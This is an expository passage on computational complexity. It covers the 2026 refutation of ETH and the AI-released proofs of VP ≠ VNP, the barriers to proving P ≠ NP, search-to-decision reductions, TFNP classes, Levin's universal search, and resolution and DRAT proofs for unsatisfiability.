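SETH implies ETH, so SETH is false too. Theorems of the form "if ETH holds, this problem needs that much time" are still correct, but they no longer show that anything is hard. The refutation also provides new algorithms. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) lists independent set and vertex cover among the problems that now have subexponential algorithms, but reports that none are known for several related problems whose solutions must be connected. The natural way to express connectedness as a formula uses about $n \log n$ variables, and with that many variables the new bound is worse than $2^n$.

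Most of the old lower bounds survive in a slightly weaker form. Brunner and colleagues propose returning to the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Stearns and Hunt put forward in 1990. They prove it equivalent to the claim that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in $O(2^{n^{1-\varepsilon}})$ time for any constant $\varepsilon > 0$. The new algorithms don't contradict this, because $n\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n}$ eventually exceeds $n^{1-\varepsilon}$. For independent set, the Satisfiability Hypothesis rules out $2^{O(n^{1-\varepsilon})}$ time, where ETH ruled out $2^{o(n)}$. It cannot distinguish exponents that differ by a logarithmic factor, such as $k$ and $k \log k$, as some of the most precise ETH results did.

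| Claim about 3-SAT with $n$ variables | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| No algorithm beats $2^n$ by a fixed margin in the base | False by 1985 |
| Some fixed $c > 0$ makes $2^{cn}$ time necessary (ETH) | False since October 2026 |
| No algorithm takes $2^{n^{1-\varepsilon}}$ time for any fixed $\varepsilon > 0$ | Open |
| No algorithm takes polynomial time (P ≠ NP) | Open |

The known gap between finding and checking has thus narrowed, but only slightly. Ignoring constants and the $\log\log n$ factor, the exponent is $n/\sqrt{\log n}$. Halving the factor $1/\sqrt{\log n}$ requires raising $n$ to the fourth power, for example from a million to $10^{24}$. Checking an assignment still takes one pass through the formula.

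In practice nothing has changed. Szeider calculated that the OpenAI algorithm with the main bound is still brute force on formulas with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses. The method with $T$ is brute force on every formula with fewer than $2^{10^{10}}$ variables. Even above these thresholds, a saving is not guaranteed. Dias and Lima traced the constants through OpenAI's appendix for formulas with a bounded number of clauses per variable, and found that the guaranteed running time stays above $2^n$ until the total number of variables and clauses has more than a billion binary digits.

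Anthropic's algorithm overtakes brute force sooner, but only beyond about $2^{8000}$ clauses, according to the paper. Majdoddin compares it with the best earlier algorithms. For formulas with as many clauses as variables, he lowers the crossover from about $2^{33858}$ to $2^{420}$ clauses. He also proves that, for general 3-SAT, no algorithm in a class that includes Anthropic's can gain anything below about $2^{6000}$ variables, so better constants alone will not make the approach usable.

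The episode matters more as a warning that problems conjectured to be hard may not be. ETH had gone unrefuted for 27 years, and another such conjecture was refuted the same month. Aaronson (2026) reports in *The Mathocalypse* that Virginia Vassilevska Williams and Josh Alman, using an idea from an Anthropic model, solved 3SUM in $O(n^{1.9992})$ time. 3SUM is the problem of finding three numbers on a list that add up to zero, and researchers had believed for decades that it takes essentially $n^2$ steps. In both cases, the evidence for hardness was largely that many people had failed to find a faster algorithm. The evidence for P ≠ NP is partly of the same kind, although a polynomial-time algorithm for 3-SAT would be far more surprising than either result.

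### Why P ≠ NP is hard to prove

Complexity theorists have proved that three broad families of techniques cannot settle the question on their own.

The oldest of these barriers, relativization, comes from oracles, which are sources of answers that an algorithm can consult but not inspect. In 1975 Baker, Gill and Solovay constructed one oracle for which P equals NP when all algorithms may consult it, and another for which P and NP differ. The first oracle is so powerful that guessing a certificate adds nothing. The second contains a hidden list, and P and NP differ because the look-up bound limits how quickly an algorithm can search it. Many proofs in complexity theory treat programs as black boxes and so remain valid whatever oracle the programs use. These include most uses of diagonalization, which constructs a problem that every algorithm in some class gets wrong on at least one instance.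 Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, draws the usual conclusion that such techniques cannot by themselves resolve P versus NP.

Another approach is to study circuits, which are networks of AND, OR and NOT gates with a fixed number of inputs. *A Little Derandomization Goes a Long Way* (2026) notes that polynomial-size circuits can simulate every polynomial-time algorithm, so a proof that SAT needs larger circuits would separate P from NP. Many circuit lower bounds start from a property that no function with small circuits has. Razborov and Rudich called such an argument a natural proof if many random functions have the property and an algorithm can test for it efficiently, given the function's full table of values. They showed in 1994 that a natural proof against general circuits would give a test that distinguishes random functions from pseudorandom ones,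 which have small circuits but look random. If strong enough pseudorandom functions exist, as cryptographers assume, there is no natural proof that SAT needs large circuits.

Algebrization extends the relativization barrier to algebraic methods. Around 1990, theorists proved several results about interactive proofs by turning formulas into polynomials, much as in the example with $T$, and evaluating them at values other than 0 and 1. These proofs use the formula's structure, so they do not relativize. In 2008 Aaronson and Wigderson gave algorithms access to a low-degree polynomial that extends the oracle's answers. The algebraic proofs still work in that setting, but some of these extended oracles make P equal to NP and others separate them. Combining this kind of algebra with diagonalization is therefore not enough to settle whether P equals NP either.

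### VP ≠ VNP

On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, the algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. VP ≠ VNP concerns two functions of a square matrix (a grid of numbers), the determinant and the permanent. For a 2-by-2 matrix with rows $a, b$ and $c, d$, the determinant is $ad - bc$ and the permanent is $ad + bc$. For an $n$-by-$n$ matrix, both functions add up all $n!$ products of $n$ entries, one from each row and each column, but the determinant gives half of the products a minus sign.

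This small difference has a large effect. Adding a multiple of one row to another leaves the determinant unchanged, so Gaussian elimination can simplify the matrix and compute the determinant in about $n^3$ steps. The same operation can change the permanent. For the matrix with rows 1, 1 and 0, 1, both functions equal 1. Adding the first row to the second gives the rows 1, 1 and 1, 2, and the determinant is still 1 but the permanent is 3. If rows represent workers, columns represent jobs, and an entry is 1 when the worker can do the job and 0 otherwise, the permanent counts the ways to give every worker a different job. An algorithm can find one such assignment in polynomial time, but Leslie Valiant showed in the 1970s that counting all of them is as hard as counting the certificates of any problem in NP.

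Valiant also proposed studying these functions with algebraic circuits, which start from variables and constants and can only add and multiply. VP contains the families of polynomials of polynomial degree that polynomial-size circuits can compute, such as the determinant. VNP contains sums of exponentially many values of such polynomials. The permanent is among the hardest members of VNP over the real numbers, so VP ≠ VNP means the permanent has no polynomial-size circuits.

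Earlier results were much weaker. *A Little Derandomization Goes a Long Way* reports that the best previous lower bound for general algebraic circuits was $t \log t$ for a polynomial in $t$ variables. *Meta-Mathematics of Algebraic Complexity* (2026) describes a superpolynomial lower bound for the permanent, but it applies only to constant-depth circuits.

Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, compares the two new bounds for the permanent of an $n$-by-$n$ matrix. Anthropic's is $2^{\Omega((\log n)^{4/3})}$ and OpenAI's is $2^{\Omega((\log n)^{5/4})}$, where $\Omega$ means "at least a constant times". Ignoring the constant, Anthropic's bound equals $n$ raised to the power $(\log n)^{1/3}$. This exponent grows without limit, so the bound eventually exceeds every polynomial, but it is much smaller than the roughly $2^n$ steps that the best known method needs. Both proofs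 end with a diagonalization, which Aaronson thinks should let them avoid the natural proofs barrier.

The theorem does not imply P ≠ NP, because ordinary algorithms may be much more powerful than algebraic circuits. For example, they can inspect individual bits and choose their next step accordingly. Lance Fortnow notes in *VP ≠ VNP* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that the theorem's direct Boolean counterpart would show only that shallow circuits of polynomial size cannot count the certificates of NP problems. That is weaker than the claim that NP has no polynomial-size circuits, and the new theorem does not imply even this weaker Boolean result. As an example of how different Boolean and algebraic circuits are, Fortnow notes that deciding whether a Boolean formula is ever true is NP-complete, but a randomized algorithm can quickly decide whether a VP circuit computes anything other than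 zero, essentially by trying random inputs.

### Is a proof close?

Aaronson was 97% confident that P ≠ NP before the ETH refutation, 95% confident after it, and 96% confident after the proofs of VP ≠ VNP. On 24 November he wrote that a proof of P ≠ NP might follow soon but that nobody knew when. The next day he wrote that he felt, for the first time, that a proof was not far off.

Fortnow is equally convinced that P ≠ NP but expects no proof in his lifetime, by human or machine. In a 3 December post on Computational Complexity, he argued that a proof must show that every efficient algorithm fails, including every possible neural network, yet researchers cannot even explain why neural networks work as well as they do. He sees no good approach to the problem. A commenter called Patrick replied that AI might soon do the equivalent of centuries of mathematics in months, and that people eventually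 proved the Kepler conjecture about packing spheres, although that also required ruling out every possible arrangement.

Events in 2026 gave each side some support. Gasarch, who shares the blog with Fortnow, recalls thinking in January that a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central conjecture about the difficulty of approximation, was 10 to 20 years away. OpenAI released one in October. But as Aaronson noted at the time, the 372 results in that release did not include a proof of P ≠ NP, "surely not for lack of trying". Predictions about dates have been poor, and Fortnow's may be too, but his objection is that we lack a method. The proofs of VP ≠ VNP do not resolve that objection, because they apply to a weaker model of computation.

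Fortnow warns that even a proof of P = NP might not give us a usable algorithm. An algorithm that solved SAT in $n^{100}$ steps would prove that P = NP, but it would be slower than trying every assignment until $n$ reached almost 1,000, when both would take about $10^{300}$ steps.

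## From yes-or-no answers to actual solutions

Most of the theory so far concerns yes-or-no questions, but a host who learns that a peaceful party of 50 exists still doesn't know whom to invite. For SAT, a solver of the yes-or-no problem can be turned into one that finds solutions. Suppose an oracle answers "yes" or "no" when asked whether a formula is satisfiable, and tells us nothing else. We can still find a satisfying assignment by fixing the variables one at a time and asking about what remains of the formula. For the four-variable formula $F$, this works as follows:

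| Question | What remains of $F$ | Answer | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is $F$ satisfiable? | All four clauses | Yes | Continue |
| With $x_1 = 1$? | ($x_3$ or $x_4$) and (not $x_2$ or not $x_3$ or not $x_4$) and (not $x_3$ or $x_4$) | Yes | $x_1 = 1$ |
| With $x_2 = 1$ too? | ($x_3$ or $x_4$) and (not $x_3$ or not $x_4$) and (not $x_3$ or $x_4$) | Yes | $x_2 = 1$ |
| With $x_3 = 1$ too? | (not $x_4$) and ($x_4$) | No | $x_3 = 0$ |
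| With $x_3 = 0$ and $x_4 = 1$? | Nothing, since every clause holds | Yes | $x_4 = 1$ |

The result is the assignment 1, 1, 0, 1. After the "no" for $x_3 = 1$, we don't need to ask about $x_3 = 0$, because the previous answer guarantees that one of the two values works. A formula with $n$ variables therefore takes $n + 1$ questions, or 101 for 100 variables.

SAT is called self-reducible because fixing a variable leaves a smaller SAT instance, which the same oracle can decide. *Efficiently Listing Projected Trees, and Equivalence of Listing and Enumeration* (2026) states the general rule. Suppose deciding an instance takes time $f$, splitting it into two smaller ones takes time $s$, and a solution consists of $d$ binary choices. Then finding a solution takes $O((f + s) \cdot d)$ time, provided that $f$ and $s$ don't grow as the instances get smaller.

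For the dinner party, we can remove guests instead of fixing variables. Suppose we want a party of three from the same five guests as before. A party of three is still possible without Ada, so we remove her. It is no longer possible if we also remove Ben, so we keep him. We can remove Cleo, but we have to keep Dan and Eva, so the party is Ben, Dan and Eva.

We don't have to trust the oracle's "yes" answers, because we can check the finished solution. If the oracle wrongly calls a formula satisfiable, we end up with an assignment that makes at least one clause false. A wrong "no" to the first question is harder to catch, because we then have no assignment to check.

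### Every NP-complete problem

For every NP-complete problem, whichever verifier we choose, a polynomial-time algorithm can also use an oracle for the decision problem to find certificates that the verifier accepts.

The proof combines self-reducibility with Cook's construction. Cook's formula describes the verifier's run on a given instance, and the first row of that run contains the certificate. If we had an oracle for SAT, we could find the certificate by fixing its bits one at a time. Our oracle is for a different NP-complete problem, but SAT reduces to that problem, so we can translate each question before asking it. For a party of 50 chosen from 100 guests, the certificate has 350 bits, so 351 questions are enough.

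This argument works only if Cook's formula preserves the certificates as well as the answer. *The Proof Analysis Problem* (2025) calls a translation with this property a Levin reduction. It consists of three fast functions. One translates instances, and the other two translate certificates, one in each direction.

If P equals NP, we could quickly find solutions as well as determine whether they exist. This is why we can learn so much about search from a theory built on yes-or-no questions.

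The method runs in polynomial time, but it has two drawbacks. The first is that each question depends on the previous answer, so we can't ask them all at once. In *Are Search and Decision Problems Computationally Equivalent?*, Karp, Upfal and Wigderson (1985) conclude that the two are equivalent for ordinary step-by-step computation, but find the matter much less clear for fast parallel computation. The second drawback is that writing out $n$ questions about a formula of length $n$ takes about $n^2$ steps. Regan, Sivakumar and Ashish Naik showed that a much faster method is unlikely. If search reduced to decision for SAT in quasilinear time, meaning $n$ times a power of $\log n$, every problem in NP would have an algorithm with a quasipolynomial running time, such as $n^{\log n}$.

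The method also needs an oracle that is right about every formula. An algorithm that works only on random instances may fail once we start fixing variables, because the smaller instances are no longer typical. *Improved Search-to-Decision Reduction for Random Local Functions* (2025) uses a different method for one such case. Someone picks a secret string of $n$ bits and publishes many output bits, each computed by a fixed rule from a few randomly chosen bits of the secret. The decision problem is to tell these outputs from random bits, and the search problem is to recover the secret. Given a fast algorithm that beats chance on the decision problem by a margin $\varepsilon$, the reduction uses it to determine whether the first bit of the secret equals each of the others, then guesses the first bit. It succeeds with probability proportional to $\varepsilon$, but it needs roughly $(n/\varepsilon)^2$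 times as many outputs as the decision algorithm.

### Knowing that a number is composite

For problems that are not NP-complete, deciding whether a solution exists can be much easier than finding one. The Agrawal–Kayal–Saxena (AKS) test of 2002 quickly decides whether a number is composite, but nobody knows a fast way for a non-quantum computer to find its factors. Epoch AI's *Improve the Best-known Classical Factorization Algorithms* lists beating any of the three leading methods as an unsolved problem.

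We can prove that a number is composite without finding a factor. If $p$ is a prime other than 3, then $3^{p-1}$ leaves remainder 1 when divided by $p$. Dividing $3^{340}$ by 341 leaves remainder 56, so 341 is not prime, but this calculation doesn't give us its factors, 11 and 31. AKS uses a more elaborate test of the same general kind.

We can find the factors of $N$ by asking a different yes-or-no question, whether $N$ has a factor greater than 1 and at most $k$. A composite number always has such a factor no larger than its square root, so 341 has one between 2 and 18. The answer for $k = 10$ is no, which leaves 11 to 18. The answers for $k = 14$, 12 and 11 are all yes, so 11 is a factor. Halving the range with each question finds a factor of any composite 1,000-digit number in at most 1,661 questions. Factoring is therefore about as hard as this decision problem, and no fast algorithm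 is known for either. Whether search reduces to decision can depend on which decision problem we start from.

### Bellare and Goldwasser's theorem

Whether search reduces to decision can also depend on the verifier. A verifier for compositeness could require a factor as the certificate, but it could also run the AKS primality test and accept an empty certificate, which is trivial to find. In *The Complexity of Decision versus Search*, Bellare and Goldwasser (1992) say that search reduces to decision for a problem if, for at least one of its verifiers, a polynomial-time algorithm with an oracle for the problem can find certificates. Compositeness meets this definition because the verifier that runs AKS needs only an empty certificate.

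They then prove that some problem in NP fails this generous test if EE ≠ NEE. EE contains the decision problems that an algorithm can solve in $2^{c2^n}$ steps for some constant $c$, and NEE contains those whose certificates an algorithm can check in that time. Nobody has proved that EE ≠ NEE, which would imply P ≠ NP.

The proof starts from a problem in NEE that is not in EE and pads its instances with zeros. An instance of length $k$ grows to length $n = 2^{2^k}$. Since $2^{c2^k} = n^c$, checking a certificate takes polynomial time in the new length, so the padded problem is in NP. It is not in P, because a polynomial-time algorithm for it would put the original problem in EE. Padding also makes "yes" instances rare. They can occur only at lengths 2, 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and so on, and they must end in the right number of zeros. Up to length 65,536 there are 31 candidates, and up to any length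 $N$ fewer than $2\log_2 N$.

Suppose a fast algorithm $W$ could find certificates for the padded problem with the help of an oracle. We could then solve the problem without the oracle by running $W$ and answering its queries ourselves. We answer no for any string that is not a candidate, and for each candidate we try both answers in separate runs. If $W$ queries only strings of length at most $N$, this produces fewer than $2^{2\log_2 N} = N^2$ runs, which is a polynomial number.

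For a "yes" instance, one of these runs gets all the right answers and produces a valid certificate. For a "no" instance, no certificate exists, so the verifier rejects the output of every run, whatever answers it got. The padded problem would therefore be in P, which is a contradiction.

*On the Computational Power of Extensional ESO* (2025) applies the theorem to classes of problems defined by certain logical formulas. Search reduces to decision for every problem in these classes, so unless EE = NEE, some NP problem is not equivalent to any problem in them under a suitable kind of reduction.

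The padded problem is artificial, and Bellare and Goldwasser could not prove the theorem from P ≠ NP alone. They suggest quadratic residuosity as a natural candidate. This is the problem of deciding whether a number $x$ is the remainder when some square $y^2$ is divided by $N$. The obvious certificate is $y$, but finding such square roots is as hard as factoring $N$, because two different roots can reveal a factor. For example, 2 and 7 are both square roots of 4 modulo 15, and their difference, 5, is a factor of 15. Deciding whether a root exists may be easier, since nobody has shown how to factor numbers with an oracle for that question.

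### Problems that always have a solution

The gap between deciding and finding is widest for total problems, in which every instance has a solution. The answer to "does a solution exist?" is always yes, but that doesn't help anyone find one. TFNP is the class of total search problems whose solutions an algorithm can check in polynomial time.

Factoring belongs to TFNP because every whole number above 1 has a prime factorization, and Pratt's certificates make it checkable. Another TFNP problem is finding two different groups of numbers with the same sum when such groups must exist. For example, any ten different two-digit numbers form 1,023 non-empty groups, but no group adds up to more than 945, so two groups must have the same sum. This doesn't show which two. With 100 numbers of about 28 digits each, two groups must again have equal sums, but there are about $10^{30}$ groups to try.

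Leslie Valiant showed that some total search problems are hard if P differs from NP ∩ coNP, the class of problems in which both "yes" and "no" answers have short certificates. Every instance of such a problem has a certificate of one kind or the other, so finding one is a total search problem. An algorithm that always found one quickly would also decide the original problem quickly, because the kind of certificate shows whether the answer is "yes" or "no".

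Researchers can't expect to show that a TFNP problem is hard by proving it NP-hard. Nimrod Megiddo and Christos Papadimitriou observed in 1991 that this would make NP equal to coNP. Suppose SAT reduced to a TFNP problem. The reduction would turn each formula into an instance of that problem, and turn any solution of the instance into either a satisfying assignment or the verdict "unsatisfiable". Every instance of a TFNP problem has a solution, so the instance for an unsatisfiable formula would have one too. That solution would be a short certificate of unsatisfiability, because a verifier could repeat the reduction, check the solution and confirm that it leads to the verdict. Few theorists believe that all unsatisfiable formulas have such certificates.

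TFNP as a whole probably has no complete problem either, according to *Total Search Problems in ZPP* (2025). Theorists therefore divide it into classes by the reason a solution must exist. The equal-sums example relies on the pigeonhole principle, which defines the class PPP.

The class PPAD relies on the fact that a line with a beginning must have an end. Its defining problem, End-of-Line, concerns a directed graph in which each vertex has at most one edge coming in and at most one going out, so the graph consists of separate lines and loops. Given the start of one line, the task is to find any other endpoint. In a graph with edges 0 → 5 → 3 → 6 and 1 → 2 → 4 → 1, starting from 0, the answer is 6. The instance provides two circuits that compute the next and the previous vertex, rather than a list of edges, so a short description can define a line with $2^{100}$ vertices. Checking an endpoint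 takes a few evaluations of the circuits, but walking to it could take about $2^{100}$ steps.

PPAD matters largely because of Nash equilibria. A Nash equilibrium assigns each player in a game a set of probabilities for their possible actions, such that no player can do better on average by changing only their own. In the equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors, both players choose each action with probability one third. John Nash proved that every finite game has an equilibrium. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) restate the known result in *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* that finding one to fine precision is PPAD-complete, even for two players. A fast algorithm for this problem would therefore give a fast algorithm for End-of-Line, and vice versa.

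Rough approximations are easier. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, a polynomial-time algorithm can find strategies for two players such that neither can gain more than about 0.31 by changing strategy. Deng and colleagues show that, assuming a conjecture called PPAD-ETH, this doesn't extend to games with more players. For any tolerance below 1, there is a fixed number of players for which the problem takes at least roughly quasipolynomial time. Under this conjecture, End-of-Line takes exponential time, ignoring logarithmic factors in the exponent. The October 2026 algorithms for 3-SAT save only factors of that size, so they don't directly contradict it.

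A related conjecture, PCP-for-PPAD, is that a certain circuit problem stays PPAD-hard even when a solution may contain small errors and ignore a fixed fraction of the gates. OpenAI announced a proof in 2026, but *Exploring the Tractability Frontier of Hylland-Zeckhauser Models* (2026) still treats the conjecture as an assumption.

PLS is the class of local search problems, in which repeated improvement must eventually stop. Suppose a host wants to seat guests at two tables to separate people who dislike each other. Each pair has a number for how strongly they clash, and the score is the total for all separated pairs. The host moves one guest at a time whenever this raises the score, and stops when no single move helps. There are only finitely many seatings, so the host always reaches one that no single move can improve. If every clash counts as 1, the host makes at most as many moves as there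 are clashes. If the numbers are large and varied, each move may raise the score only slightly, and the process can take exponentially many moves. Finding a seating that no single move can improve is PLS-complete.

Some of the evidence that these classes are hard comes from cryptography. *No Polynomial-Time Algorithm For Tarski Fixed Points Unless Cryptographic Assumptions Fail* (2026) concerns functions on a grid that preserve order, so that raising an input never lowers the output. Tarski's theorem guarantees that such a function maps some point to itself, but under the paper's assumptions no polynomial-time algorithm can find such a point. In *TFNP in the Random Oracle Model*, Fleming, Göös and colleagues (2026) proved that PPAD is hard on average when everyone can query a completely random function, meaning that any solver limited to polynomially many queries has a negligible chance of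 success. PLS and PPP were already known to be hard in this setting. This is strong evidence, but the setting is idealised. Without the random function, nobody has derived the hardness of PPAD, PLS or PPP from the mere existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to invert.

Given an algorithm for a total problem, finding an instance on which it runs too long or gives a wrong answer is itself a search problem with a fast check, since we can run the algorithm and test its output. Ben-David and Ebtehaj (2026), in *The Metacomplexity Structure of Search Problems*, prove that polynomial-size circuits solve at least one of these two problems at infinitely many sizes. The theorem doesn't provide a way to find those circuits.

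### Universal search

Leonid Levin's 1973 paper contained a second theorem, which received far less attention than the one on universal problems. As *levins great discoveries* (2011) puts it in modern terms, every search problem has an algorithm that is as fast as possible, up to a constant factor and an added polynomial in the length of the input. Levin gave no proof, but he later explained that the idea came from Andrey Kolmogorov's work on measuring information with universal machines.

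The algorithm, now called universal search, needs only a verifier. It runs every possible program on the instance in parallel and uses the verifier to check each output. *the best algorithm ever* (2023) illustrates this with factoring, where most programs crash or print nonsense, but some eventually print two numbers whose product is the input. Running the programs one after another would fail because many never stop. Universal search therefore works in phases and gives longer programs less time.

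In phase $i$, it runs each program of length $l \le i$ bits for $2^{i-l}$ steps, including the time to check the output. If no complete program is the beginning of another, which is easy to arrange, the shares $2^{-l}$ add up to at most 1, so the phase takes at most $2^i$ steps in total. Now suppose that some program of length $l$ produces a correct solution, and that running it and checking the result takes $t$ steps. It finishes in the first phase with $2^{i-l} \ge t$. In that phase $2^i < 2^{l+1}t$, and all the phases so far have taken fewer than $2^{i+1}$ steps, so the total is less than

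$$4 \cdot 2^l \cdot t,$$

apart from the overhead of simulating programs. The factor $4 \cdot 2^l$ depends on the program but not on the instance. The bound holds for every program that solves the problem, including those that nobody has thought of yet.

Universal search therefore already gives us a factoring algorithm within a constant factor of the best possible, although nobody knows how fast it is. If P equals NP, universal search already finds satisfying assignments in polynomial time, because a fast decision algorithm would give a fast search program by self-reduction, and that program is on the list. The October 2026 algorithms imply that universal search has always taken only $2^{o(n)}$ steps on satisfiable 3-SAT formulas. It runs forever on unsatisfiable formulas, and *On Optimal Inverters* accordingly notes that the method covers only instances that have a solution.

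The constant factor makes universal search useless in practice. If the best program is 50 bits long, the factor is about $4.5 \times 10^{15}$. A program of 1,000 bits, or 125 characters, is still very short, but its factor is about $4 \times 10^{301}$. Even if that program solved SAT in a single step, trying every assignment would have a better guaranteed running time for formulas with fewer than about 1,000 variables. A later variant reduces the factor to 5 by running only programs that it can prove correct and fast, but the search for proofs adds a fixed amount of time that is also enormous.

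Anyone with a fast, reliable checker can thus define a nearly optimal search method without understanding the problem. The method isn't necessarily fast, because universal search needs exponential time if every program that solves the problem does. The checker also has to be right about everything the programs might print. With the faulty Sudoku checker that only adds up rows, columns and blocks, universal search would probably return the grid of 5s long before it found a real solution, because a very short program can print that grid.

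## Proving that no solution exists or that none is better

When a SAT solver reports that a formula has no satisfying assignment, there is no assignment to check, and the report could come from a bug. A claim that a solution is the best possible is hard to check for a similar reason, since confirming that a party of 50 is peaceful doesn't show whether a peaceful party of 51 is possible.

The class coNP contains the decision problems whose "no" instances have short certificates. Equivalently, $L$ is in coNP if there are a polynomial $p$ and a polynomial-time algorithm $V$ such that

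$$x \in L \iff V(x, w) \text{ accepts for every } w \text{ with } |w| \le p(|x|).$$

This is the definition of NP with "every" in place of "some". If the problem is whether a formula is unsatisfiable, $w$ is an assignment and $V$ accepts if $w$ makes a clause false. The claim that a neural network gives no wrong answer on any input in some range has the same form.

Unsatisfiability is coNP-complete. If a problem is in coNP, its "no" instances have certificates, so Cook's construction turns each instance into a formula that is satisfiable exactly when the answer is no. If every unsatisfiable formula had a short, quickly checkable proof, so would every "yes" instance of a problem in coNP, and NP would equal coNP. Nobody has proved that the two classes differ. A proof would also show that P ≠ NP, because swapping the "yes" and "no" answers of a fast algorithm gives a fast algorithm for the opposite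 question. P could still differ from NP if every unsatisfiable formula had a short proof, because those proofs could be hard to find.

### Problems with short proofs either way

Some problems belong to both NP and coNP. Suppose each of several workers can do certain jobs, and we want to give every worker a different job. An assignment proves that this is possible. If it is impossible, a theorem that Philip Hall published in 1935 guarantees that some group of workers can do fewer jobs between them than there are people in the group. For example, if three workers can do only the same two jobs, pointing them out proves that no assignment exists, however many other workers there are.

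The question of whether $N$ has a factor greater than 1 and at most $k$ is also in both classes. The prime factorization of $N$, with a Pratt certificate for each prime, proves the answer, whether it is yes or no. For $N = 341$ and $k = 10$, the answer is no because $341 = 11 \times 31$ and both primes are greater than 10.

The job problem has a fast algorithm, and so do linear programming and primality, which theorists placed in both NP and coNP before anyone had a polynomial-time method. No such method is known for factoring on ordinary computers. Short proofs for both yes and no answers therefore suggest that a problem may be easy, but do not guarantee it.

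### "There is" followed by "for all"

Other questions combine the two kinds of condition. One is whether some shorter formula has the same satisfying assignments as $F$. Two clauses of $F$ are "not $x_1$ or $x_3$ or $x_4$" and "not $x_1$ or not $x_3$ or $x_4$". Whichever value $x_3$ has, one of them reduces to "not $x_1$ or $x_4$", so that single clause can replace both, and the formula shrinks from 12 terms to 8. In general, somebody who proposes a shorter formula must also show that it agrees with the original on every assignment. The question therefore has the form "there is a $w$ such that, for every $u$, $V(x, w, u)$ accepts".

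Problems of this form, together with those that start with "for every", make up the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. NP and coNP are the first level, and each further level adds one more alternation between "there is" and "for every". If P equals NP, the entire hierarchy equals P. A fast algorithm could then decide the inner "for every $u$" part, which would put the whole problem in NP and therefore in P. Under the weaker assumption that NP equals coNP, the entire hierarchy equals NP.

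### Resolution and the pigeonhole principle

The step that shortened $F$ is an example of resolution, the simplest widely used system for proving formulas unsatisfiable. Resolution derives "$A$ or $B$" from the clauses "$x$ or $A$" and "not $x$ or $B$", where $A$ and $B$ stand for any further terms. A refutation is a series of such steps that ends with the empty clause, which no assignment satisfies.

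Suppose a formula consists of the clauses "$a$ or $b$", "$a$ or not $b$", "not $a$ or $c$" and "not $a$ or not $c$". The first two give $a$, the last two give "not $a$", and together these give the empty clause. These three lines rule out all eight assignments. If the formula had another 100 variables, with any number of clauses about them, the same three lines would rule out all $2^{103}$ assignments.

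Every unsatisfiable formula has a resolution refutation, but some have only very long ones. The standard example is a formula stating that $n + 1$ pigeons occupy $n$ holes without sharing. It has a variable $p_{ij}$ for "pigeon $i$ is in hole $j$", a clause for each pigeon saying that it is in some hole, and a clause for each hole and each pair of pigeons saying that they are not both in it. With 11 pigeons and 10 holes, this makes 110 variables and 561 clauses. Counting the pigeons and holes makes it obvious that the formula is unsatisfiable, but resolution has no way to count them. Armin Haken proved in 1985 that every resolution refutation of these formulas has at least $c^n$ clauses, for some constant $c > 1$.

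A small addition removes this obstacle. Extended resolution also lets a proof introduce new variables as abbreviations. Cook used this in 1976 to give pigeonhole refutations of polynomial length. If a pigeon $i$ is in the last hole, move it to the hole of the last pigeon, and then forget both the last pigeon and the last hole. The new variable

$$q_{ij} = p_{ij} \text{ or } (p_{in} \text{ and } p_{n+1,j})$$

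describes the arrangement after the move. Now $n$ pigeons occupy $n - 1$ holes, still without sharing. Repeating the step leads to two pigeons in one hole, which a clause forbids.

Haken's theorem therefore applies to only one proof system and doesn't rule out short proofs of the pigeonhole formulas in others. Nobody has proved that any family of formulas needs very long proofs in extended resolution. Cook and Robert Reckhow showed in 1979 that NP equals coNP exactly when some proof system with fast checking has polynomial-length proofs for all unsatisfiable formulas. Proving that the two classes differ would therefore mean proving that no such system exists.

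### The proof files of SAT solvers

Most modern SAT solvers guess values for some variables, follow the forced consequences, and on reaching a contradiction add a clause that excludes the combination responsible. If the formula has no solution, the ordered list of these learned clauses is a proof of that. To check each clause, a program assumes that the clause is false and follows the forced consequences until it reaches a contradiction. The solver's search amounts to resolution, so it takes exponential time on pigeonhole formulas no matter which values it guesses.

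Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016), in *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer*, describe a more powerful file format called DRAT, and illustrate it with eight clauses on four variables:

$$(a \text{ or } b \text{ or not } c),\ (\text{not } a \text{ or not } b \text{ or } c),\ (b \text{ or } c \text{ or not } d),$$
$$(\text{not } b \text{ or not } c \text{ or } d),\ (a \text{ or } c \text{ or } d),\ (\text{not } a \text{ or not } c \text{ or not } d),$$
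$$(\text{not } a \text{ or } b \text{ or } d),\ (a \text{ or not } b \text{ or not } d).$$

The proof adds "not $a$", then "$b$", then the empty clause. The first step is unusual because assuming $a$ forces nothing else. It is allowed because $a$ appears in only three clauses, and in any satisfying assignment where $a$ is true, the other clauses make at least one other term true in each of those three. We could then switch $a$ to false and still satisfy every clause, so adding "not $a$" cannot make a satisfiable formula unsatisfiable. The other two steps are ordinary. With $a$ false, assuming "not $b$" forces $c$ to be false and $d$ to be true, which violates the third clause, so $b$ must hold. But $b$ forces $d$ to be false and $c$ to be true, which violates the fourth clause, so the proof can add the empty clause.

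Steps of the first kind make DRAT as powerful as extended resolution, up to a polynomial factor. A program can check a DRAT proof in time cubic in its length, but the proof itself can be very long.

Heule and his co-authors used the format in a proof about Pythagorean triples, whole numbers with $a^2 + b^2 = c^2$. They proved that the numbers from 1 to 7,824 can be divided into two parts so that neither contains a whole triple, but that the numbers from 1 to 7,825 cannot. A computer can check a division of the first 7,824 numbers in a second. For 7,825, the formula had 3,745 variables after simplification, which allow about $10^{1127}$ assignments. The program split the formula into a million cases and refuted each one, and the complete proof filled almost 200 terabytes.

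| Step for $n = 7{,}825$ | Cost |
|---|---|
| Splitting into cases | 21,900 CPU hours |
| Refuting the cases | 13,200 CPU hours |
| Checking the proof | about 16,000 CPU hours |

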